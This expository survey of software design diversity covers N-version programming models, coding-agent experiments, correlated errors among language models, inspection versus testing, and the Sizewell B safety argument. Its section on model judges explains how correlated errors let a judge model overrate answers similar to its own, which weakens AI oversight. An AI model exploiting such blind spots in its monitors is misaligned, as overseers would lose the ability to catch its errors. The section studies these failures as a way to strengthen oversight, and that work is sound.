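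This result requires the uniform pairs to be equally good. It isn't enough for single versions to have the same average pfd. Suppose that method C has a difficulty of 0.05 on A's hard demands and 0.0006 on the rest, so its versions also have an average pfd of 0.0011. Two C programs fail together on about 25 demands in a million, but a C program and an A program fail together on about 50. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different method may produce such unreliable programs that two versions from the better method would be safer. But two mediocre methods that complement each other can also beat the two best ones.

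Systems that take a majority vote are even less predictable. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of rare demand. Programs from method A always fail on the first and second kinds, those from B on the first and third, and those from C on the second and third. Three A programs fail together on two of the three kinds. A trio with one program from each method fails on all three, because two of its programs are wrong each time. If one correct program were enough, the mixed trio would never fail.

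Designers often give the channels different sensors as well, for example by measuring an aircraft's speed in two physically different ways. This protects well against a sensor breaking. Littlewood and colleagues argue that it does not justify claiming that design faults in the software that processes the readings are independent, because the same situations may still be difficult for both sets of developers.

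### When keeping the teams apart helps

Both models assume that the teams have no contact and that no chance event affects them both. Real projects rarely meet this condition. A manager may send both teams a correction to the specification, or the client may bring forward the delivery date for both versions.

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examined one common influence, the use of the same set of tests on both versions. Suppose that a demand has a difficulty of 0.1 before testing. Half of the possible test sets would lead testers to remove every fault affecting that demand, and the other half would leave the faults in place. If each version gets its own randomly chosen set, each fails on the demand with probability 0.05, and both fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. If both versions get the same randomly chosen set, there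 is a 50% chance that the faults remain in both, in which case both fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The overall probability that both fail is then 0.005, twice as high as with separate sets, although each version is just as reliable.

Here too, the extra failures come from a variance, but across test sets instead of demands. If tests are expensive to write but cheap to run, Popov and Littlewood still suggest running both sets on both versions, which makes the versions more alike but removes more faults. The danger is greater when testers have no oracle and look only for disagreements between the versions. In the worst case, the versions give the same wrong answer whenever both fail. Testers then find only the failures that occur in one version alone, so each version improves but the pair becomes no more reliable.

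Salako and Strigini generalized this analysis to any influence that varies by chance and affects both teams. They found fairly strict conditions under which separating the teams, by replacing a shared influence with two separate ones of the same kind, cannot increase the pair's average pfd. This holds if the two teams follow statistically identical processes. If the processes differ, it holds as long as the influence never tends to make a demand harder for one team and easier for the other. A changing deadline probably meets this condition, since less time makes mistakes more likely for both teams.

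However, everything else has to stay the same. Dropping a shared round of testing would remove a common influence but leave more faults in each version. Giving each version its own tests removes the influence without leaving those extra faults.

Some shared influences are useful. A manager might let the teams choose their own algorithms but require the second team to avoid the first team's choice. The choices would no longer be independent, and Salako and Strigini hope this could make the teams' mistakes negatively correlated. That would depend on the algorithms having different weaknesses.

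Boeing rejected diverse software for the 777 so that its engineers could communicate. Salako and Strigini object that this treats the choice as one between complete isolation and no diversity, when partial communication might be better than either. For example, correcting a mistake in the specification removes a likely cause of faults in both versions, but the correction may also spread one team's view of the problem to the other. They have no general rule for when such communication does more good than harm, because that depends on the size of each effect.

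### Why the models can't certify a particular pair

To measure θ(x) directly, an engineer would have to run many programs, all written separately from the same specification, on demand x. A real project usually has two, so the variance and covariance are unknown in practice. The theorems show only which of two policies is better on average, not by how much.

An assessor also needs to know about the two programs that the teams actually delivered. Each program either fails or succeeds on a given demand, so the relevant covariance is between two lists of zeros and ones. Calculating it would require knowing every demand on which each program fails, and anyone who knew that could repair the faults.

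As a partial remedy, Littlewood and colleagues suggest testing the versions separately on different classes of demand. Suppose testers can recognize the hard 1% of demands in the first example, perhaps because it corresponds to a particular mode of the plant, and find that each version fails on 10% of those demands and 0.01% of the rest. Multiplying the two versions' failure rates within each class and then averaging across the classes gives 100 joint failures per million demands, whereas multiplying their overall rates gives 1.2. The true figure is likely to be higher still, because difficulty probably varies within each class too. A regulator could therefore reject any claim that the pair is more reliable than the class-by-class result.

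Control software is harder to model than a protection system. A flight-control program reads its sensors repeatedly and stores values between readings, so one wrong value can affect its later outputs. Two versions may soon hold different stored values. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a long period of operation, such as a whole flight, as one demand.

Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, tried to make the theory more usable by modeling faults instead of individual demands. Each possible fault has a probability p of being in a delivered version and a probability q of causing a failure on a given demand. If the faults affect separate sets of demands, the average pfd of one version is the sum of all the p × q. For a pair it is the sum of all the p² × q, because both teams must make the same mistake. It follows that

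average pfd of a pair ≤ pmax × average pfd of one version,

where pmax is the probability of the most likely fault. An assessor who believes that no fault has more than a 10% chance of surviving into a delivered version should therefore expect a pair to be at least ten times as reliable as a single version, on average. This needs only one estimate, and it doesn't require independent failures.

The guarantee is weaker for an assessor who wants high confidence in one particular system. If pfds roughly follow a normal distribution, a pmax of 10% improves any confidence bound by a factor of at least three, and a factor of ten requires a pmax of 1%. Popov and Strigini acknowledge that the launch interceptor data do not fit a normal distribution.

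Estimating pmax is also difficult. Several different mistakes can make a program fail on the same demands, so an assessor who considers each mistake separately may set pmax too low. Assessors would also have to base their estimates largely on faults they have seen before, which tend to be easy to find, so they would know least about the faults most likely to remain in both versions.

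## AI coding agents given the same specification

The cost of hiring several teams has largely confined N-version programming to a few industries. A coding agent, a language model connected to tools for writing, running and correcting programs, removes most of that cost. Agents can work without any contact with each other, but their models were trained on overlapping text and code, so they may still make the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues gave coding agents the original launch interceptor specification to find out how often the resulting programs fail on the same inputs.

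### Forty-eight programs and one shared mistake

Ron and colleagues used five agent systems running 23 models, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200-case acceptance test. The researchers ran the remaining 48 programs on the same million random inputs, using a new reference program, which they checked with 82 tests, as the oracle.

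These programs were more reliable than the students' programs, averaging 387 failures per million inputs compared with 698, and 27 of them never failed. However, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115.36 expected if they had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 29.20, far too high to be due to chance.

Most of the coincident failures come from one geometry mistake. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program has to find the smallest circle that encloses all three. For two of these conditions, many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The circumcircle is larger if the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees, and otherwise the two circles are the same. For example, a circle of radius 5 centered at (5, 0) encloses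 the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle gets this wrong.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is doubtful for this mistake, because the meaning of fitting inside a circle is clear enough. Their explanation is more plausible for a smaller fault, in which programs by one Gemini model measured an angle around the other side of the corner. The two measurements are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the supplied comparison function, and the specification does not make clear which to use. Four of the students had trouble with the same function when they compared cosines.

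Changing the language or the agent did not prevent the shared mistake. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of those 121 pairs, 87 combined different agents and 81 different languages. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent whose accepted programs, 11 in all, never failed.

### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible trios. Trios failed 130.99 times on average, compared with 387.44 for single programs, and 68% of the trios never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But this is only a threefold improvement, compared with nineteenfold for voting among the students' programs.

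The paper does not list every program's failures, but one set of counts matches its published averages, number of failing trios and number of pairs with identical failures. These counts are inferred rather than taken from the raw data. In this reconstruction, 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of them fail on no others. The other two are the worst program, with 10,469 failures in total, and one with about 970. Two further programs share ten failures, and another fails alone on about 435 inputs. Shape of Code reports 424 to 426 coincident failures within each language, where the paper has 419.

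The reconstruction makes it possible to separate failures on the 419 shared inputs from all the others. The table gives averages per million inputs.

| | One version | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 419 shared inputs | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| All other failures | 230.3 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387.4 | 131.0 |

Voting prevents only about one in six of the failures on the shared inputs, but almost all of the other failures, about nine-tenths of which come from the worst program. This is because 18 of the 48 programs fail on a shared input, which gives it a difficulty of 0.375. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula for majority voting, a majority of three versions then fails on it about 31% of the time. Five versions would reduce this only to about 27%. If seven more programs had contained the mistake, more than half would have been wrong, and voting would have made these failures more common.

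A developer who picks a trio at random therefore has about a 31% chance of picking one that fails on all 419 shared inputs. Only 46 of the 17,296 trios fail on any other input. The acceptance test was unlikely to catch the mistake, since 200 random inputs have about an 8% chance of including one of the 419.

The worst program also makes the dependence look weaker than it is. With it included, there were 3.7 times as many coincident failures as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students. That program failed 10,469 times, so its failures should often coincide with others by chance, which raises the expected number. Without it, the expected number would be about 31 and the actual number would still be 429, about 14 times as many.

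These results come from one small problem, and its logical structure may exaggerate coincident failures, as Bishop pointed out for the original experiment. Ron and colleagues also generated only one program from each combination, so their results don't show how much an agent's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

### Does mixing models or languages help?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered far more problems. They chose 224 from programming contests that were neither too easy nor too hard for existing models. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C, C++, Java and Rust in response to three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. With five samples of each combination, there were 900 programs per problem.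 The researchers discarded the 41% that failed basic tests and compared the rest on ten ordinary tests and an average of about 20 edge cases per problem, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

Their measure compares two programs at a time. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, independent failures would overlap on F₁ × F₂ / T tests on average. Like Knight and Leveson's statistic, the score Z is the excess of observed shared failures over this number, measured in standard deviations.

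Suppose two programs each fail two of ten tests. If their failures were independent, they would share 0.4 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.53. If they fail the same two tests, Z is (2 − 0.4) / 0.53, or about 3.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. On ordinary tests, an average of 66% of each problem's pairs shared significantly more failures than independence predicts. The measure assumes that all tests are equally difficult, so a high score does not prove that two programs contain the same fault. They may just have failed the same hard tests, which is enough to produce dependence in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

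A low score does not prove that the faults are different either. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in the grid.

Voting raised the average reliability, meaning the share of problems on which every test succeeds, from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. To judge how much dependence between versions reduced the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues compared this improvement with the one expected if versions failed independently. Overall, voting achieved 43% of the expected improvement with three versions and 44% with five. The table shows how these percentages changed when the versions came from the same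 or different sources.

| Source of the versions | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same prompting style | 41% | 42% |
| Different prompting styles | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped somewhat, and changing the prompt made little difference. The choice of models also mattered. The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three versions and 69% with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Mixing models is therefore most useful to a developer who does not know which one is best. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest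 models, so more capable models might give different results.

### When models choose the same wrong answer

When two models give the same wrong answer, a developer can't detect the error by comparing their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

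Models agreed on more of their mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, so a buyer could easily have taken their answers for independent opinions.

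Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance, so a score of zero means that two models agree no more often than that. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

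This seems to contradict Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The results probably differ because Nogueira and colleagues compared their strongest models mostly with weaker ones, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. A later study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), supports this explanation. When models judged which of two answers was better on the RewardBench test set, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies. The correlation was 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

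Forecasting errors can be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The comparison is loose because the people and the models answered different questions.

Researchers often convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r, it is

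n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. However, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

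The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how a larger group fails. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions and each gets two wrong. In one case, all three fail on the first question and each fails alone on one of the others. In another, all three get the first question right and a different pair fails on each of the others. Every pair shares exactly one error in both cases, so the correlations are identical. But a majority vote gets one question wrong in the first case and three in the second.

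Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied the questions that every model gets wrong. Voting or any other method of choosing among the models' answers cannot get these right. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a question that every model gets wrong.

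A majority vote can miss the right answer even when at least one model gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Using one model to check another

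Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's answers. If the judge works out its own answer and compares the two, it will accept any mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating a judge's answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked them wrong on questions it could not answer but they could.

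Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own (average correlation 0.84). Accuracy explains part of this, since models similar to a capable judge tend to be accurate. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues note that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores, because they could not make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

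A judge from another company may still make many of the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On a set of safety comparisons, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

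A weaker but less similar judge may catch more mistakes, at the cost of more false alarms. The six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong on about 11% of the RewardBench comparisons. From their average correlation, a second leading model would be wrong about half the time when the first was wrong, and would therefore miss about half of its errors. A small open-weight model was wrong far more often overall, on 34% of the comparisons. But because its errors were nearly unrelated to those of the leading models, it would miss only about 43% of the first model's errors. It would also dispute about a third of the first model's correct decisions, compared with about 6% for the second leading model. (These are rough estimates from average rates.)

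Adding five open-weight judges to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate, at 93.3%, although they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. On the safety comparisons, however, the mixed group was more accurate than those three, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A developer therefore cannot choose a panel by accuracy or diversity alone.

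Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring both on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on a panel. Kim and colleagues similarly advise calibrating each judge separately for each model it will assess. These methods require someone to know the right answers. Goel and colleagues worry that people will rely more on model judges as mistakes become harder to detect, which is when trusted answers will be hardest to obtain.

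## Inspection and testing find different defects

A developer with only one program can still use diversity by checking it in different ways. Inspection means reading the code, or a document such as the design, to look for mistakes. Testing means running the program and comparing its outputs with the specification. The two methods probably have different weaknesses, because testing reveals only faults that the chosen inputs trigger, while a reader can consider any input but may misunderstand the code. Several experimenters have given people programs with known faults to see which faults each method finds. Overlap is easier to measure in these experiments than for N-version programs, because many people can search for the same faults.

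### Reading code and running it

In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) had 59 experienced professionals look for errors in a small program, using seven methods. Walkthroughs and inspections, in which a group goes through the code together, were about as effective as methods that ran the program. Pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings did best on both errors found and cost. Some methods were better at finding certain types of error, but individuals also varied enormously. Two people may therefore find different errors even with the same method, so the success of the pairs doesn't prove that mixing methods helps.

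*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) reports a larger experiment, run between 1982 and 1984 with 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals averaged ten years of experience. The experiment used four programs of 145 to 365 lines: the text formatter from Myers's experiment, a plotting routine, a set of list-handling functions and a bibliography database. These contained 34 faults, most of which the original programmers had made.

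Each participant used three techniques, each on a different program. In code reading by stepwise abstraction, the reader works out what each small part of the program does, combines these findings into a description of the whole, and compares that with the specification. In functional testing, the tester uses the specification, without seeing the code, to choose inputs, including values at the edges of the permitted ranges. In structural testing, the tester uses the code to choose inputs, aiming to run every statement. The structural testers saw the specification only after running all their tests, and then used it to judge the outputs.

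The table gives the average number of faults that participants found in a program.

| Group | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |
| 32 professionals, 1984 | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |

Code reading was the most effective technique for the professionals, although they had mainly used functional testing before and believed it worked best. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 per hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. Among the 1982 students, reading and functional testing were about equally good and structural testing was worse. The differences in the small 1983 group could easily be due to chance.

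Basili and Selby also sorted the faults by type. A control fault sends the program down the wrong path, for example because a condition is wrong. An interface fault involves something outside the module, such as passing the wrong value to another routine. The table shows the average share of each type that participants found. It excludes one fault, a spelling mistake.

| Type of fault | Number of faults | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
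|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 2 | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Computation | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Control | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Interface | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Data | 3 | 21% | 28% | 27% |
| All faults | 34 | 54% | 55% | 41% |

Reading and functional testing found almost the same share of the faults overall, but reading was better at finding interface faults and functional testing was better at finding control faults. The interface result may be partly due to one program, the list-handling functions, which contained six of the 13 interface faults. The professionals found faults in that program especially quickly by reading.

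Structural testing found only 39% of omissions, where the programmer had left something out, compared with 56% for reading and 61% for functional testing. This is understandable, since a tester who chooses inputs by looking at the code cannot target code that is missing. The two groups of testers ran 97% of the program's statements on average, and the share they ran was not correlated with the number of faults they found.

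A tester can also trigger a fault and fail to notice it. The test inputs exposed 68% of the faults on average, but testers reported only about 70% of the faults they had exposed. For example, most testers who triggered an error message containing the words "word to long" in the text formatter did not report the spelling mistake. Choosing different inputs helps expose more faults, but it does not help testers recognize wrong outputs. Someone who misreads the specification might accept both the faulty code and its output.

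The professionals also overestimated their success, estimating that they had found 75% of the faults when they had found about 50%. Code readers' estimates correlated fairly well with their results (0.79), but functional testers' estimates had no relationship to theirs. A tester's belief that they were thorough is therefore poor evidence that few faults remain.

### What survives replication

Other experimenters have disagreed about which method is best. According to Basili and Selby, Hetzel found in his 1976 thesis that code reading was less effective than functional testing, and that a mixture of reading, functional testing and structural testing was no more effective than functional testing alone. Combining methods may not help if it means doing less of each. Kamsties and Lott repeated Basili and Selby's experiment in 1995, and Juristo and Vegas later based a series of experiments on it.

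Roper, Wood and Miller (1997), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, repeated the experiment with 47 students and small C programs. The three techniques were about equally effective overall, but the best one depended on the program and its faults. Combinations of techniques were consistently much more effective than any technique alone.

Differences between the experiments may explain some of the disagreement. Hetzel and Myers used code-reading methods other than stepwise abstraction. Basili and Selby gave readers code without comments, which removed an advantage readers normally have. Their structural testers aimed to run every statement, while those in the 1997 experiment aimed to take every branch, testing each decision both ways. This stricter target may be why structural testing no longer came last, although the people, programs and faults were different too.

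*What do we know about defect detection methods* (Runeson, Andersson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed ten experiments and two case studies and found the results somewhat inconclusive. It recommended inspection for requirements and designs, and testing for code. It also suggested that inspection and testing might complement each other because they find different types of defect.

These replications have not confirmed any general ranking of the methods. They give more support to the findings that the best method depends on the program and its faults, and that a combination of methods finds more faults than one method alone. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because adding a search cannot reduce the number of faults found. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know whether a different method would find more additional faults than a second round of the same one.

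### Five techniques on the same programs

Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, compared a wider range of techniques on separately written versions of a program. They used code reading by stepwise abstraction, a combination of functional and structural testing, and static data-flow analysis, which traces, without running the program, how it sets and uses its variables. They also used run-time assertions, which are checks that programmers insert to catch impossible values while the program runs, and voting, which can reveal a fault when versions disagree.

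*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a University of California thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that most of the detected faults were each found by only one of the five techniques. Independent techniques could produce the same result, so it does not necessarily mean that these were unusually complementary. If each of five techniques independently found 20% of the faults, together they would find about 67%, and 61% of those would be found by only one technique. If each found 30%, the share would be 43%. A small overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how many faults each technique found.

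The thesis concludes that voting cannot replace testing, because voting among untested versions may improve reliability too little for important systems. Although testing works very differently from voting, it also tends to miss the faults that make versions fail together, so it does not fully compensate for voting's weaknesses.

### Each fault has its own chance of escaping

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, adapted the difficulty function to the search for faults. For each fault i, let θA(i) be the probability that one round of technique A misses it. A round might be an inspection by a randomly chosen reader or a set of randomly chosen tests. If separate people apply techniques A and B without influencing each other, both miss fault i with probability θA(i) × θB(i). Averaging over the faults gives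 Littlewood and Miller's formula for two programming methods, with faults in place of demands:

P(A and B both miss a fault) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

As with two versions written by the same method, using the same technique twice leaves more faults undetected than if the two rounds were independent, unless every fault is equally hard to find. The faults that remain after the first round are mostly hard ones, which the second round will probably miss too.

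Adding a different technique can remove more faults than repeating the first one, even if the different technique is weaker on its own. Suppose a program contains ten faults. Seven are ordinary slips, each with a 10% chance of escaping an inspection and a 60% chance of escaping testing. The other three come from a rule that readers often misunderstand, and each has a 90% chance of escaping an inspection but only a 20% chance of escaping testing. The table gives the average number of faults left.

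| Checks | Slips left | Misunderstandings left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspection | 0.70 | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| One round of testing | 4.20 | 0.60 | 4.80 |
| Two inspections | 0.07 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| Two rounds of testing | 2.52 | 0.12 | 2.64 |
| One of each | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.96 |

Inspection is the better technique on its own, but after one inspection, a round of testing leaves fewer than half as many faults as a second inspection would. It would take eleven inspections to do better than one inspection and one round of testing.

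A developer who assumed independence would wrongly choose a second inspection over testing. Each inspection misses 34% of the faults, so the developer would expect two inspections to leave 0.34 × 0.34 × 10, or about 1.2 faults. Testing misses 48%, so they would expect one inspection plus testing to leave 0.34 × 0.48 × 10, or about 1.6. This calculation underestimates the faults left after two inspections and overestimates those left after an inspection and testing.

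Leaving fewer faults does not always make a program more reliable, because some faults cause many more failures than others. Suppose that each slip causes a failure on 10 demands in 10,000, and each misunderstanding on 1. If developers repair every fault they find, the program will fail on average about 3 times in 10,000 demands after two inspections and about 5 times after one inspection and one round of testing, even though the mixed approach leaves fewer faults. If the failure rates were reversed, the program would fail about 6 times after the mixed approach and about 24 times after two inspections. Testing with inputs drawn from normal use is more likely to reveal the faults that cause the most failures.

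Littlewood and colleagues proved that one round each of techniques A and B is better than two rounds of either, provided that two rounds of A would be as effective as two rounds of B. With more rounds and techniques, spreading the work as evenly as possible is best under similar conditions, as with channels. A developer could try to meet the condition by adjusting the effort, for example by giving testers more time if testing is the weaker technique. If one technique is much better, repeating it may be the right choice. For example, if a technique has a 10% chance of missing each fault, two rounds have only a 1% chance. Replacing the second round with a technique that misses more than 10% of faults would make the result worse, however different that technique was.

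The model also assumes that the two searches are separate. If a tester reads the inspector's report first, or one person does both jobs, a misunderstanding can carry over from one search to the other.

### Railway signaling faults

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with data from an earlier experiment. Researchers visiting railway signaling contractors had noticed that code checking and functional testing tended to find different faults. But the contractors did not use the two methods independently, and their staff and projects varied, so the researchers recreated the tasks in a laboratory.

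The researchers recruited 88 computer science students and trained half in each method. After excluding some participants, they had results from 27 checkers and 36 testers. Each participant examined two simulated signaling programs, each containing eight faults of kinds found at the contractors' sites. The researchers chose only faults that either method could reveal. Real programs may also contain faults that one method could never find, in which case a second method would be more useful than it was here.

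Some faults were far easier to find with one method than the other. For example, 94% of the testers missed a fault that only 15% of the checkers missed, while 78% of the checkers missed another fault that only 19% of the testers missed. Nobody used both methods, but the miss rates for each fault show how well a randomly chosen checker and a randomly chosen tester, working separately, would do between them on average. The table gives the results, calculated from the published data and rounded.

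| Who finds the fault | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checker and tester | 31% | 25% | 28% |
| Checker only | 27% | 31% | 29% |
| Tester only | 21% | 26% | 24% |
| Neither | 20% | 18% | 19% |

The "tester only" row shows what testing adds after checking. A tester working alone would find 52% of the faults, but the checker would also find 28%, so testing adds 24%. Wagner, in *Software Quality Economics for Combining Defect-Detection Techniques*, proposes subtracting this overlap when estimating the value of a technique used later in a project. He also estimates what the later technique would have found by itself. Without that second estimate, a manager who judged testing only by the faults it found after checking would credit it with less than half of what it could find alone.

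Littlewood and colleagues compared this mixed pair with two people using the same method. The table gives the share of faults that both people would miss.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

The mixed pair did best in both programs, although testing was the weaker method. In program 1 it did best despite a slightly positive covariance, which made it a little less effective than it would have been under independence. In program 2 the covariance was negative, so the pair did better than it would have under independence.

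Most of the benefit came from having a second person. One checker missed 43% of the faults. A second checker would have reduced this to 24%, and a tester to 19%, so a second checker would have provided about three-quarters of the improvement from adding a tester. This fits Myers's finding that pairs did well when they worked separately and pooled their results.

The evidence for a negative covariance is also weak. Across both programs, the correlation between the two methods' miss rates works out to about −0.25, which could easily be due to chance with only 16 faults. But even with no correlation, the mixed pair would still have had an advantage over repeated checking, which left about a third more faults than independence predicts.

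### Predicting the result for a new program

These results describe 16 particular faults, which a new program is unlikely to contain. Littlewood and colleagues therefore grouped the faults into classes that might recur. Four of the faults involved the labels that describe a train's permitted route over a section of track. Engineers work out each label from the track layout using a rule, and the fieldwork had shown that they made mistakes both when writing labels and when checking other people's. In the experiment, checkers missed 70% of these four faults and testers missed 29%. For the other 12, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%.

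A plausible explanation is that a checker has to apply the same rule as the author and can make the same mistake. The same kind of shared difficulty caused coincident failures in the launch interceptor programs. A tester, by contrast, watches how the signaling handles the train and may notice the fault without working out the label.

Littlewood and colleagues estimated from only the miss rates for the two classes that a mixed pair would miss 18.8% of the faults, close to the 18.9% calculated from the individual faults. Their estimate for two checkers was 20.7%, below the 24.4% calculated from the individual faults, because it ignored differences in difficulty within each class. Class averages can therefore make repeating a method look more effective than it is.

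The difference matters in one of their examples, a new program in which half the faults involve route labels. Calculated from class averages, the share of faults missed is 19.2% for two testers and 19.4% for a mixed pair, so repeating testing appears slightly better even though the covariance is negative. When the calculation uses individual faults and gives each class half the weight, two testers miss 23.4% and the mixed pair 19.5%. The example therefore does not show that repeating testing is better, although it can be in principle.

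The same method gives a rough estimate of how well code reading and functional testing would have worked together in Basili and Selby's experiment, which did not measure pairs. Multiplying the two miss rates within each type of fault, including the spelling mistake, and weighting the types by their number of faults suggests that a reader and a tester would both miss about 28% of the faults. If their misses were independent across all the faults, they would both miss about 26%. The estimate is higher because both techniques found most of the computation faults and few of the data faults, although each was significantly better at finding one type of fault. Differences between faults of the same type could make the true figure higher or lower.

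## Two-legged safety arguments and the Bloomfield–Littlewood calculation

Checking a program in two different ways leaves fewer faults in it, but a regulator still has to decide whether the program is safe enough to use. British nuclear inspectors faced this decision in the early 1990s, when the operator of Sizewell B proposed to rely on software to shut down the reactor in an emergency. The inspectors asked for two separate arguments that the software was safe. Bloomfield and Littlewood later used probability theory to calculate how much confidence a pair of arguments can support.

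### The two protection systems at Sizewell B

According to Hansard (1989), the official record of the British Parliament, the designers intended the reactor's computerized primary protection system to protect against all faults and its hard-wired secondary system to protect against the "less unlikely" ones. This makes sense because a frequent fault needs more protection than a rare one. If a fault happens once a year, a pfd of one in 10 million leaves an average of one unprotected event in 10 million years. For a fault that happens once in 10,000 years, a pfd of one in a thousand achieves the same result, so the primary system might be enough by itself.

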